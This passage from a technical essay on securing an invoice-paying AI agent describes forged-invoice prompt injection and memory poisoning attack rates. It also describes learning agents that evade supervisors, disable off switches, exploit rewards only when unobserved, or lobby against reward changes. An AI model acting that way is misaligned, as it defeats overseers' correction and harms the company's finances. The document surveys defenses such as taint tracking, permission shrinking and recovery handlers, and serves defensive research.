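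The last field, money reserved for a reply, has no obvious counterpart because nobody is going to place adverts. Deleting it could make the harmless threat more effective than the harmful one, because the prospect of a reply might have led the supplier to lower its demand. Without that prospect, the supplier could ask for more. The researchers describe nearly the same problem, in which the target of a negative campaign can run a positive one, and they consider it unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

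Third parties cause a similar problem, because an attack on the company might also draw in one of its customers, who would have no interest in burned banknotes. For such cases, the researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the agent with each kind of threat. This test wouldn't require anyone to decide in advance which responses correspond.

### Missed detections

If the first step misses a threat to burn money, the model receives the original text and will probably ignore it. With m as the share of misses, p_o as the chance of giving in to the ordinary threat and p₀ as the chance of giving in to an untranslated threat to burn money, the wrapped agent gives in with probability

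`(1 − m)·p_o + m·p₀`

If p_o is 40%, m is 5% and p₀ is zero, the assistant gives in to 38% of threats to burn €500, compared with 40% of advert threats. That small gap can be enough to make the supplier go back to threatening adverts. If the supplier always carries out its threat after a refusal, threatening adverts earns it 0.40 × 1,840 − 0.60 × 500 = €436 on average, while threatening to burn €500 earns it 0.38 × 1,840 − 0.62 × 500 ≈ €389.

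The company can offer a discount by making the harmless threat slightly more profitable for the supplier than the harmful one. For example, if the wrapper translates a threat to burn €420 into a threat to spend €500 on adverts, the supplier earns about €439 from the harmless threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes this kind of adjustment as a way to compensate the threatener for the risk that the target won't respond as promised. If the discount is too large, threatening the company becomes more profitable than it was before.

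The discount is hard to set because the company doesn't know the supplier's costs. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information as an obstacle. A supplier that owns an advertising agency might place €500 worth of adverts for €100, so it would have little interest in burning €420.

Some models erred in the other direction. They took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to pointless threats until the researchers clarified the instructions. Even correct detection can be exploited by people who could never have made the harmful threat, since anyone with €500 in cash can threaten to burn it. If the wrapper translates a letter from a stranger who has no way to damage the company, it may give that person a credible threat for the first time, unless the translation also accounts for what the sender could really do.

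### Whether the other side believes it

All of this assumes that the supplier knows how the assistant will respond. In the experiment, the researchers wrote the threats themselves, so they didn't have to convince a threatener. A real supplier can't inspect the company's wrapper. If it doubts that the assistant will take a threat to burn money seriously, it will threaten the adverts instead, and the wrapper will pass that threat on unchanged. The company is then no better or worse off than without the wrapper.

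Showing the supplier the code would help only partly. The supplier would also need to know that its messages pass through the wrapper, and that the company won't switch the wrapper off after a threat to burn money arrives. The company would have good reason to switch it off then, because carrying out that threat wouldn't harm it.

A subtler problem is that the company may become less willing to give in to any threat. For example, bandits might demand part of a caravan's goods. Against real weapons, the caravan's owner gets a payoff of 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting. If both sides have agreed to use harmless weapons and treat them as real, he gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. He will therefore tell his guards to resist. The bandits will then get −1 instead of the 3 they got with real weapons, so bandits who expect this will keep their real weapons.

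One reply is that the owner should commit to resisting harmless weapons only as often as he would have resisted real ones if there were no agreement. That would remove the bandits' objection if they could verify it, but nobody can observe what he would have done in that case. The translating wrapper has the same gap, because it keeps the assistant's responses to the two threats equal but doesn't stop the company from later instructing the assistant to refuse both.

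The Center on Long-Term Risk treats verification as an open question. It raises the possibility of giving an AI system a real surrogate goal and having it handle the whole negotiation, because other parties might then only need to verify the change to its goals. A wrapper seems harder to verify, since the owner can remove it without changing the model.

### Decisions made outside the wrapper

The same agenda points out that an agent can respond to harmless and harmful threats in the same way without any broad change to its preferences. The wrapper is a clear example, because the model inside it never becomes averse to burning money. This probably explains why the wrapper had so little effect in the scenarios without threats.

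The design also suggests a limit, though this is an inference because the experiment tested only single decisions. When the agent plans outside the wrapped calls, it has no surrogate goal. If the assistant reviews the week's correspondence outside the wrapper to decide which disputes to settle first, it reads the supplier's original letter, finds a threat that harms nobody, and may put that dispute last. It might also note in its memory that the supplier's threats are empty. A later call would then receive that note alongside the translated threat, and the two responses would no longer match. If the assistant delegates the negotiation to a second agent, it has no reason of its own to give that agent the same wrapper.

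## Why stopping one decision can leave the problem in place

Blocking a payment can leave the underlying problem in place, just as a note in the assistant's memory can outlast the threat-translating wrapper. When the output check stops a payment to the thief, the company keeps its money. But the mismatch in account numbers also shows that someone is forging the company's invoices and that `approve` has accepted one of them, and blocking the payment fixes neither problem.

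In a procedure with state, `(r, s′) = D(s, x)`, the output check can replace the result r with a safer one, but the agent still carries the new state s′ into its next decision, `D(s′, x₂)`. If s′ contains the cause of the bad result, that cause will affect the next decision too. The cause may also lie outside the agent, such as a password that a thief has copied. Kim and colleagues likewise argue that defenses for single components can't secure an agent by themselves.

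A surviving cause is dangerous because it can lead to repeated attempts, and every check misses some. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The attacker doesn't have to make all these attempts, because an honest invoice from the same supplier can trigger one if the assistant has stored the thief's account number.

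Some faults affect only the blocked decision. If the model misread a decimal point on a blurred scan, the company only has to have the invoice read again.

### Four versions of the invoice

In the simplest version, the assistant saved a note when it read the hostile invoice: "Supplier 4417 has a new bank account, verified by finance." The register lookup blocks the payment, but the note stays. When the supplier's next honest invoice arrives, the assistant may request a payment to the thief again, and the lookup will probably block that too. But an employee who has to make an urgent transfer by hand may ask the assistant for the supplier's account number. The lookup runs only in the payment tool, so it doesn't check the assistant's answer, and the employee may send the money to the thief. The company has to delete the note and anything the assistant has derived from it, such as a monthly summary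 of changed bank details.

Suppose the hostile invoice also asked for the password to the company's bank portal. The check blocks the payment, but according to the log, the assistant emailed the password to the thief an hour earlier. The thief can now log in and transfer money without the assistant, so blocking all of the assistant's payments would not stop the thief. The company has to change the password and end any session the thief has already opened.

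A false invoice can also distort a plan. On Monday the assistant has €3,000 to spend this week. It puts a forged bill for €1,840 first because it is marked overdue, and postpones an honest supplier's bill for €1,500. On Tuesday the check blocks the forged payment, but the €1,840 is still set aside, the honest supplier is still waiting, and the assistant may already have written to apologize for the delay. No payment rule forbids these effects. The assistant has to drop the false invoice, plan the week again and correct any letter it sent.

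In the last version, a thief breaks into the paper supplier's email account and sends new bank details from the supplier's real address. The check finds the mismatch and holds the payment. The assistant then emails the supplier to confirm the change, and the thief replies that it is correct. If an employee updates the register because of that reply, the check will approve every later payment to the thief. The company therefore has to stop accepting confirmations from that address until someone has reached the supplier by telephone. It also has to review any details that changed after the break-in. The company can at best observe the break-in, and only the supplier can recover its account.

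### How long planted text lasts

Researchers have tested the memory case repeatedly. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), malicious content that an agent stored in one session influenced a later one without further action by the attacker. This happened with both agents tested, Hermes and OpenClaw, and for every class of attack, but Hermes was much more vulnerable. The paper concludes that agents that write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison, although the same freedom helps them with long tasks.

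*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that commercial assistants stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts with ChatGPT-5.4, 24 of 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 with Kimi K2.6. The paper also estimated how often the whole attack would succeed, from storing the memory to acting on it. If the later request was related to the planted content, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of tests of a model's general behavior and in 3–66% of tests of its actions as an agent. If the request was unrelated, the rates were at most 1% and 5%. A false note about bank details could therefore do nothing for weeks and take effect when the supplier's next bill arrives.

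Ordinary testing may not reveal such a note. *MemPoison* (2026) evaluated ten agents without defenses and found 91–97% accuracy on clean material, but a 55–67% rate of corruption by planted content. Agents that kept text as intact records were the most vulnerable, while those that broke it into separate facts resisted better. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that planted content reached later tasks in all five memory systems it tested. Planting was usually easy, but only 60.75% of attempts succeeded on Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session. The paper suggests that this extraction may drop some of the planted information.

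These percentages come from attacks that researchers staged, so they don't show how often companies suffer them. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also warns that an earlier study used largely idealized settings when it claimed success rates of over 95% for planting content and over 70% for most of the resulting attacks. The earlier study reported that moderation with Llama Guard and attempts to clean the memory didn't stop its attack, because the planted text looked plausible and harmless.

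### Asking more of the wrapper

One objection is that a wrapper can keep its own memory. After blocking the forged invoice, it could add the thief's account number and the sender's address to a blocklist. This takes little effort and stops the thief from repeating the same attempt. But the thief can open another account, and the false note can affect decisions that mention neither the number nor the address.

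To catch those decisions, the wrapper would have to track which notes, plans and letters depend on the hostile invoice. It would need to keep a second copy of much of the assistant's state and update it whenever the assistant summarized, rewrote or deleted something. If the copy stopped matching the assistant's actual state, the wrapper would block legitimate payments or pass corrupted ones. Even with a perfect copy, the wrapper could only block corrupted results, and the assistant would keep producing them.

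Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, describe how hard it is to clean such state. Summarizing the conversation preserves the injection, clearing the stored context loses everything useful, and keeping it leaves the contamination in place. They conclude that systems with state can't forget attacks. This seems too strong for an agent that records where each memory came from (covered in the next section), but it fits an assistant that keeps one long, unsorted text.

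The wrapper could instead block everything after it detects an attack. That protects the company's money from the assistant, but nobody gets paid, and anyone could stop all payments by sending one forged invoice. A false alarm would also stop them. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest invoices, independently of one another, the chance of processing 100 of them without a shutdown is only about 37%. Blocking all payments to one supplier is more reasonable, and a short halt can give an employee time to investigate. Even a complete halt would not stop a thief who logs in to the bank with a stolen password.

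A third option is for the wrapper to add a warning to the next input, such as "An earlier invoice from supplier 4417 was forged. Ignore the bank details in it." This could counteract the false note, since models often follow such text. For example, MENTOR's written advice helped agents comply with a company's procedures. But a warning is only an instruction in a prompt, and the model may not follow it. In the main failure that *Hidden in Memory* identifies, a model works the planted memory into its answer while still appearing to do what the user asked. Such a model might accept the warning but still use the false account number, without connecting the two.

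The wrapper would also have to repeat the warning in every later call that might use the note, including calls outside the wrapper. The assistant could store the warning in its memory instead, but then the company has changed the agent's state and is no longer relying on the block.

### Agents that learn while a check overrides them

A rented model doesn't learn between invoices, so it is likely to request the blocked payment again if given the same state and input. An agent that learns from rewards may change its behavior after a block, but not always in the way its developer wants.

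Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with what they call a modified-action Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in situation s chooses action a with probability π(a | s), collects a reward and moves to another situation. The function π is its policy. Langlois and Everitt add a function for the probability that action a actually takes effect:

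`P_A(a | π, s)`

Without overrides, P_A equals π(a | s). If a shield replaces every payment to an unregistered account with "hold", those payments have a probability of zero under P_A, and "hold" has a higher probability than under π. What the agent learns depends on how its learning algorithm treats the difference between P_A and π.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives a small example, restated here for invoices. In the inbox, an assistant can pay an invoice for 1 point or refer it to an employee for 0.9 points. Referring the invoice keeps the assistant in the inbox. Paying it moves the assistant to the payment queue, where it can pay again for 1 point, but half the time a supervisor forces it to hold the payment, for 0 points. Points at each step count half as much as points at the step before.

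- If nobody intervenes, always paying is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.
- Always referring is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8.
- With the supervisor, always paying is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. This assumes full points for every step after the second.

The supervisor has therefore made referring the better choice. Whether the assistant learns this depends on its algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, which brings a reward r and leads to situation s′, they move the entry for that step toward a target:

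`Q-learning: r + γ · (largest value of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)`

`Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that takes effect next`

γ is the discount, 0.5 in the example. When the supervisor forces a hold, both algorithms record the 0 points under "hold" and leave the queue's entry for "pay" unchanged. Q-learning always uses the largest entry, which is 2 for "pay", so paying in the inbox keeps its value of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The assistant keeps paying however often the supervisor intervenes, as long as it still gets to try every action sometimes. Sarsa uses the entry for "hold" about half the time, so the value of paying in the inbox falls below 1.8, and the assistant learns to refer invoices and avoid the supervised queue.

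Orseau and Armstrong wanted the result that Q-learning gives. They describe a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it has a reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as well as if no one would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property, and Sarsa gains it if a′, the next action in its update, is the one the agent's own policy would have chosen, even when an operator forces a different one. Langlois and Everitt call this variant virtual Sarsa and the usual version empirical Sarsa.

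A payment agent that ignores overrides has no reason to evade the supervisor, but it also doesn't learn from blocked payments that it shouldn't pay unregistered accounts. It will keep requesting those payments, and one will go through if the check ever fails.

Langlois and Everitt compared these algorithms and evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward. They used two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random.

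| Algorithm | Response to overrides | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Avoids situations where it expects them | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Adapts fully | Yes | No |

A developer would want "no" in both columns, and none of the algorithms achieved this. Some developers can get it by choosing which action the learner records. If Q-learning records the action that took effect, it ignores the override. If it records the action the agent proposed, it treats the override as part of the environment, and the agent learns to avoid it. This option exists only when the override depends solely on the situation and the action the agent chooses. A company could use it to teach an agent not to request payments to unregistered accounts, but the agent might instead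 learn to avoid the check.

In another test, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it act in the real task. Q-learning openly tried to exploit a flaw in the reward, and the supervisor caught it. Evolution strategies earned more reward by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its lower reward, because the supervisor can see from its failures that the reward is wrong. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions.

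*Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores how overrides work. Developers who select agents for high reward may therefore end up with ones that adapt to overrides. It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models, because the test worlds were tiny and the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover learners that store a separate value for each situation and action.

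### Holtman's safety layer

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a layer that lets authorized people use an input terminal to replace an agent's reward function, the rule that scores outcomes. A correction to this function affects all later decisions, whereas an output check corrects only one. However, a capable agent might protect its current reward function, for example by deceiving the people who want to change it.

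The layer counters this by compensating the agent for each change. At each step, the agent receives

`i(x, x′) + V_p(s) − V_i(s)`

Here i is the current reward function, which scores the change in the world from x to x′, and p is the function from one step earlier. V_p(s) and V_i(s) are the total rewards the agent could expect from situation s onward if it pursued p or i forever, respectively. When nobody has changed the function, p and i are the same and the last two terms cancel.

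Holtman's example is a car factory. The agent at first earns 20 points a step for petrol cars. The public then comes to prefer electric cars, and under the new reward function the agent can earn only 10 points a step. Without discounting, the agent earns 60 points over three steps if nothing changes. If the change comes after the first step, the agent receives 40 − 20 = 20 points as compensation for the reward it loses over the last two steps. It then earns 20, 10 + 20 = 30 and 10, which is also 60, so it gains nothing by delaying the change. Without compensation it would earn only 40. In Holtman's simulations, an uncompensated agent spent part of the factory's resources on lobbying against the change, while the compensated agent never lobbied.

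The compensated agent's model of the world can predict the coming change perfectly, but the agent chooses its actions as if the current reward function will last forever. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under an old policy until the day the new one takes effect.

The blindness can be wasteful. In one simulation, the agent stopped production just before the change to build equipment for petrol cars, which it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on the equipment for electric cars, which later broke and left the factory idle. Holtman prevented this with a large penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars, but a designer has to foresee which abilities the agent will need. The layer also doesn't always prevent lobbying. In a version where people might disable the petrol-car equipment if the agent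 seemed faulty, the agent sometimes lobbied to delay that.

In the earlier version of this layer in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), agents have an incentive to protect the layer's key elements, which helps keep it working. Holtman's proofs assume that the agent maximizes an explicit reward function. A company that rents a language model to read its invoices usually has no such function to replace. Even if it did, replacing the function wouldn't undo the leak of a password that the assistant had already sent to a thief.

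## How a detection can change the rest of the agent

After the register lookup blocks the forged payment, something still has to delete the false note, change the leaked password and redo the week's plan. All of this is beyond the wrapper's reach, so the company also needs a handler, which is code outside the wrapper that receives the verdict and changes the agent's state in response. If `(r, s′) = D(s, x)`, the handler H adds a step:

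`v = check(x, r)`

`s″ = H(v, s′)`

The agent's next decision then starts from the repaired state s″ instead of s′. If the verdict v raises no alarm, H returns s′ unchanged.

### What the handler needs

A verdict of "blocked" gives the handler nothing to work with. For the forged invoice, a useful verdict might be:

`{verdict: deny, finding: account mismatch, source: mail 5127, supplier: 4417}`

The handler can start with the source field. The check can fill in this field only if the account number has a provenance label, which records where a piece of data came from and how much the company trusts it. Ordinary code should write every field so that the hostile email can't pass instructions to the handler.

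The handler also needs authority that the assistant lacks, such as the right to delete memories, withdraw permissions and change passwords. It has to find and end background processes of the kind that Toyoda and colleagues list, because withdrawing access to a tool, such as the payment tool, wouldn't stop them.

Finally, the agent has to store its state in pieces that the handler can change separately. If the memory is one long text, the handler can only keep it or erase it. Separate records that list their sources, called parents here, allow a smaller repair:

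`{id: note 301, text: "Supplier 4417 has a new account", parents: [mail 5127]}`

### From verdict to repaired agent

Suppose the assistant reads mail 5127 at nine o'clock. It saves note 301, copies the new account into a monthly summary, puts the €1,840 bill first in its plan and emails the bank portal's password to the thief. At ten it requests the payment, and the lookup finds the mismatch. The repair could go as follows:

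1. The wrapper blocks the payment and sends the verdict to the handler.
2. The handler suspends payments to supplier 4417 and pauses the assistant's background processes and scheduled jobs, so that nothing changes the state during the repair.
3. It saves a copy of the state, in case an investigator needs it or the alarm is false.
4. It collects everything derived from the email. This is the smallest set T that contains mail 5127 and every record with a parent in T. Here T contains the note, the summary, the plan and the email with the password.
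5. Because a password has left the company, the handler changes it and ends every open session at the bank.
6. It removes the note and has the assistant rebuild the summary and the plan from the remaining records.
7. An employee telephones the supplier and looks through the morning's bank transactions for transfers that the thief made.
8. The company runs an old, honest invoice from supplier 4417 through the assistant without sending money. If the assistant requests the registered account, the handler allows payments to the supplier again.

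The assistant keeps what it knows about every other supplier. The handler should do step 5 as soon as it finds the leak, because the thief may already be logging in.

### AWDRAT

*AWDRAT* (Balzer, Shrobe and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that did most of this for conventional software. The name stands for architectural differencing, wrappers, diagnosis, recovery, adaptivity and trust management. MIT and the company Teknowledge did the work with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

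Each method the software can use comes with a model of what should happen at every step, including the conditions that must hold before and after it. AWDRAT generates wrappers that compare the running program with this model, and other wrappers keep backup copies of important data. When the program departs from the model, a diagnostic component works out which resources an attacker may have compromised and updates the probabilities in a trust model. AWDRAT then restores damaged data and chooses how to continue. It can also change a stolen password or add a defense against the attack it has observed.

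The trust model matters because a compromised resource can still be useful. In the report's example, a computer called Grant crashes, and its work could move to Harding, a computer that has shown signs of intrusion. If the intruders only guessed a user's password and stored pirated software on Harding, moving the work there is reasonable. If the system protects an embassy and the intruders may have gained full control of Harding, a slower computer with no signs of intrusion is the better choice.

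AWDRAT makes such choices by comparing expected values. For the invoice assistant, suppose that using the language model saves €200 of staff time a day, while a simpler program saves €120. If the model's memory contains a false account number, using it that day costs €1,840. With q as the probability that the memory is corrupted, the language model is the better choice only if

`200 − 1,840·q > 120`

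This holds when q is below about 4.3%. In the earlier example of a million inputs, an alarm from one detector was real 0.94% of the time, which is too low to justify switching. If a second, independent detector also raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack rose to about 47%, which is more than enough. For both figures, we assume that every real attack corrupts the memory.

Developers must do a lot of work before AWDRAT can protect their software. They have to divide it into separate methods and describe what each one requires and how well it performs. Preferably, they also write several methods for the same job. Balzer and colleagues, who developed AWDRAT, say in their final report to their funder that it exceeded its program's goals, both in their own experiments and in an exercise where a red team was assigned to attack it. The design would be harder to apply to a language model, because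 nobody can write down the correct intermediate steps inside the model. The wrappers could only compare the model's tool calls and stored records with an expected sequence.

### Labels that follow the data

Diagnosis is easier if the agent has recorded the source of each value from the start. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this for agents that use tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Like the earlier designs with a privileged and a quarantined model, CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The privileged model writes a short Python program from the user's request alone. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy function checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

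CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it runs. One of its example rules fits the invoice assistant almost exactly:

`AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))`

AG means "always, on every path through the program". A tainted value is one derived from an untrusted source. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their labels, so copying a tainted account number into a new variable leaves it tainted. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address likewise stays tainted.

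If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT finds a path that leads to the violation, describes it in plain language and prompts the privileged model to repair the program. The detection changes the agent's plan before any tool runs, so there is nothing to undo. The check may reject some safe programs because it assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times.

The rule about tainted payments stops the forged invoice, but it also stops every genuine invoice whose account number and amount come from an email. The company can have the program take the account from the register and the amount from the purchase order instead. A strict system may still treat both as tainted because the email supplied the order number for the lookup, so the company has to declare that these lookups return trusted values. If a supplier asks for only €920 until the rest of the paper arrives, that amount appears only in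 the letter, so someone would have to approve the payment.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses based on prompts or filters, because a task may need a generated program, repairs after errors and extra calls to the quarantined model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that Python features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a purpose-built language.

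Labels can also disappear when one agent writes to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The first two agents treated an attacker's instruction in the database as data. But the coordinator then included a summary of that data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. If the company splits its assistant into one agent that reads mail and another that makes payments, an attacker could exploit the same gap with a forged invoice.

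Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The separate channels made the agents less useful, though only modestly so for the strongest models. A company that protects each agent separately is still at risk despite the 0.2% figure, because the researchers' example shows that an attack aimed at the gap can succeed.

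### Permissions that shrink

Most agents put everything they read into one context instead of tracking each value separately, so any part of that context may influence the next action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a basic planner that handles this by combining the label of each new message with the label of the agent's whole state. Once the assistant has read one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted. The paper calls a similar rule for the model's responses sound but possibly too conservative.

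A less drastic approach removes only the rights that the task no longer needs. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a list of permitted tool calls for each task and to update it as the agent learns more. For example, the assistant may begin with permission to read the mailbox and consult the register. Once the assistant has looked up supplier 4417, the model can limit payments for the current invoice to the registered account.

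A solver, which is a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares each new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P permits, Progent applies the change automatically only when

`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

Any other change needs approval. A hostile email may cause the language model to propose a new permission to email outsiders, but the solver will detect that the new policy allows calls the old one didn't.

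With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the approval requirement gave no protection, and the improvement came from how well the language model wrote the policies. When they denied every expansion, fewer attacks succeeded, but a task that turned out to need another tool could fail. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

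Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so reviewing them may be practical. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a tired employee can still approve the wrong one. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test in which attackers adapted to a monitor of this kind. Progent withstood it, but the test used a single attack template.

*Agenra*, previously titled AgentFlow, also removes permissions that the agent has used or that have become suspect. The company can permit one payment to whatever account a particular register lookup returns. If a later lookup returns a different account, Agenra invalidates the account for the rest of the task. It counts the permission as used before the payment tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. This prevents a double payment when the bank's reply gets lost, but after an ordinary outage the honest supplier has to wait for someone to grant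 a new permission.

Giving permissions back can cause unexpected damage. Suppose the assistant may pay supplier B once and supplier A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. The company then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. If the assistant pays A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer pay B, but it can pay A again. *Agenra* describes this problem with file deletions and provides a program that can certify that some changes preserve every workflow the old permissions allowed. The certificate doesn't establish that the new permissions are safe, because adding permission for a second payment to A would also preserve every old workflow.

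Removing an agent's rights can prevent harm without helping it complete its task. In one of Agenra's tests, the agent had to send a public summary of a private report, and attackers tried to make it send the whole report. An agent based on the Qwen model sent the whole report in 15 of 20 attacks without the guard and in none with it. The agent completed all five deliveries when there was no attack, but under attack it completed only 5 of 20, with or without the guard.

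### A way to continue after a refusal

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, try to solve the problem of an agent that loses its rights and can't get on with its work. APPA gives the agent a label (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read its data and t is its level of trust. When the agent reads something with the label (R′, t′), its own label becomes

`(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))`

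Each new document can only shrink the set of readers or lower the level of trust. If only a trusted assistant can make payments, the assistant loses that right once it reads a suspicious email, and reading more documents can't restore it.

When APPA refuses a call, it returns possible remedies. The agent may have to complete an earlier step, pass the data through a trusted cleaning program or ask for an exception. A person, a fixed rule or another model can grant the exception. The exception leaves the agent's label unchanged and covers only one exact call, so approving one €1,840 payment doesn't authorize another.

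The agent can also avoid losing the right by reading the email in a temporary branch, which starts with a copy of the agent's context and its current label. The branch may return only values of types fixed in advance, such as booleans, bounded numbers or choices from a list, and APPA then discards the branch's context. The main agent never reads the email's text and can still make payments. As with the parser described earlier, a hostile email can make the branch return a false value of a permitted type. The company therefore has to decide whether to trust the values, and it would still need the register lookup.

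APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 trials. If the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%, but they were not independent because the researchers repeated 44 task designs with different models, prompts and random runs. Much of the agent's ability to complete tasks depended on recovery. On a benchmark of company workflows, an agent with the full system completed 88% of tasks. It completed 35% without the suggested remedies and 56.5% without temporary branches. Security was the same in all three cases.

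The developers ran these tests themselves. On the company workflows, the rival configurations did much worse, but their policies lacked several rules the tasks required, such as sending something exactly once. On the other benchmark, APPA completed fewer tasks than one rival when both used the DeepSeek model, although that rival let many attacks through when the prompt encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions.

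### Undoing what has already happened

If the assistant has already acted on a false note, the company needs to reverse the note's effects. The simplest method is for the handler to restore a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the whole state. Suppose the company saves a checkpoint on Monday and discovers the false note on Thursday. Restoring Monday's copy removes the note, but it also erases the assistant's record of the invoices it has paid since then, so the assistant may pay them again. The record of completed actions therefore has to stay outside the checkpoint. APPA follows this rule when it discards a branch, erasing the branch's context but keeping a record of its payments in the shared log.

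Deleting only the tainted records preserves more untainted work, but it depends on finding them all. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that taint spreads through paraphrase, influence on the agent's decisions and memories that last between sessions. For example, the assistant may read the forged bill, decide that the honest supplier can wait and save the note "Pay supplier B next week," which contains no words from the bill. Their tool, NeuroTaint, traced such connections much better than a conventional label-based method on a benchmark of 400 scenarios.

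*Tether* runs commands on a temporary copy of the files and observes which files and network addresses they use. Because it can't always determine exactly what a command has done, it deliberately overestimates how far information may have spread. A handler that deleted notes based on this estimate would miss fewer tainted notes but delete more untainted ones. It would do better to move doubtful notes where the assistant can't read them and delete them only after a review.

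Restoring the agent's state can't remove effects outside the agent. The company can sometimes offset an earlier action, though not erase it, with a compensating action such as canceling an order or sending a correction to a supplier.

| Effect of the attack | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| False note in memory | Remove it and rebuild what depends on it | Decisions based on it |
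| Payment waiting at the bank | Cancel it | A delay |
| Payment already in the thief's account | Ask the bank to recall it | The loss, if the thief has withdrawn the money |
| Leaked password | Change it and end open sessions | Anything the thief copied or transferred |
| Leaked bank balance | None | The thief's knowledge of it |

Compensating actions need checks of their own. A thief could claim that the company received the same payment twice by mistake and ask for a "refund", and a handler that didn't check the bank statement would pay it. Some effects, such as a leaked balance, can't be repaired well, so the company has to hold the action until the check has finished.

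### Switching to a simpler controller

When a detection doesn't identify which parts of the assistant are still reliable, the handler can put a simpler system in charge. Control engineers developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify with a simple one that performs less well but can reliably keep the system safe. A third component monitors the system and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

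The switch must happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a learned controller drives a car and the simple one only brakes. At speed v, with a switching delay t and a braking rate b, the distance d to an obstacle must satisfy

`d > v·t + v²/(2b)`

At 20 meters per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 meters per second squared, the car needs 50 meters to stop. An alarm at 45 meters is correct but too late. The general rule, similar to the one for shields, is that the complex controller may take an action only if the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterward.

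For invoices, the simple controller can be an ordinary program that pays only when the account, order, amount and delivery record all match, and refers everything else to an employee. In the earlier example, the company must still have €10,000 in the bank after it pays €30,000 in wages tomorrow. If diagnosing an alarm takes an hour and the assistant can spend €2,000 in that time, the company must switch to the simple program before the balance falls below €42,000. Otherwise, the program might take over with less than the €40,000 it needs, and it cannot recover what the assistant spent.

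This program must not read the assistant's memory, or it could pay the thief for the same reason. The program keeps control until the handler has repaired the assistant, whereas a fallback model takes over only a single request. Until then, an honest supplier with an unusual invoice has to wait for an employee to handle it.

### False alarms and deliberate ones

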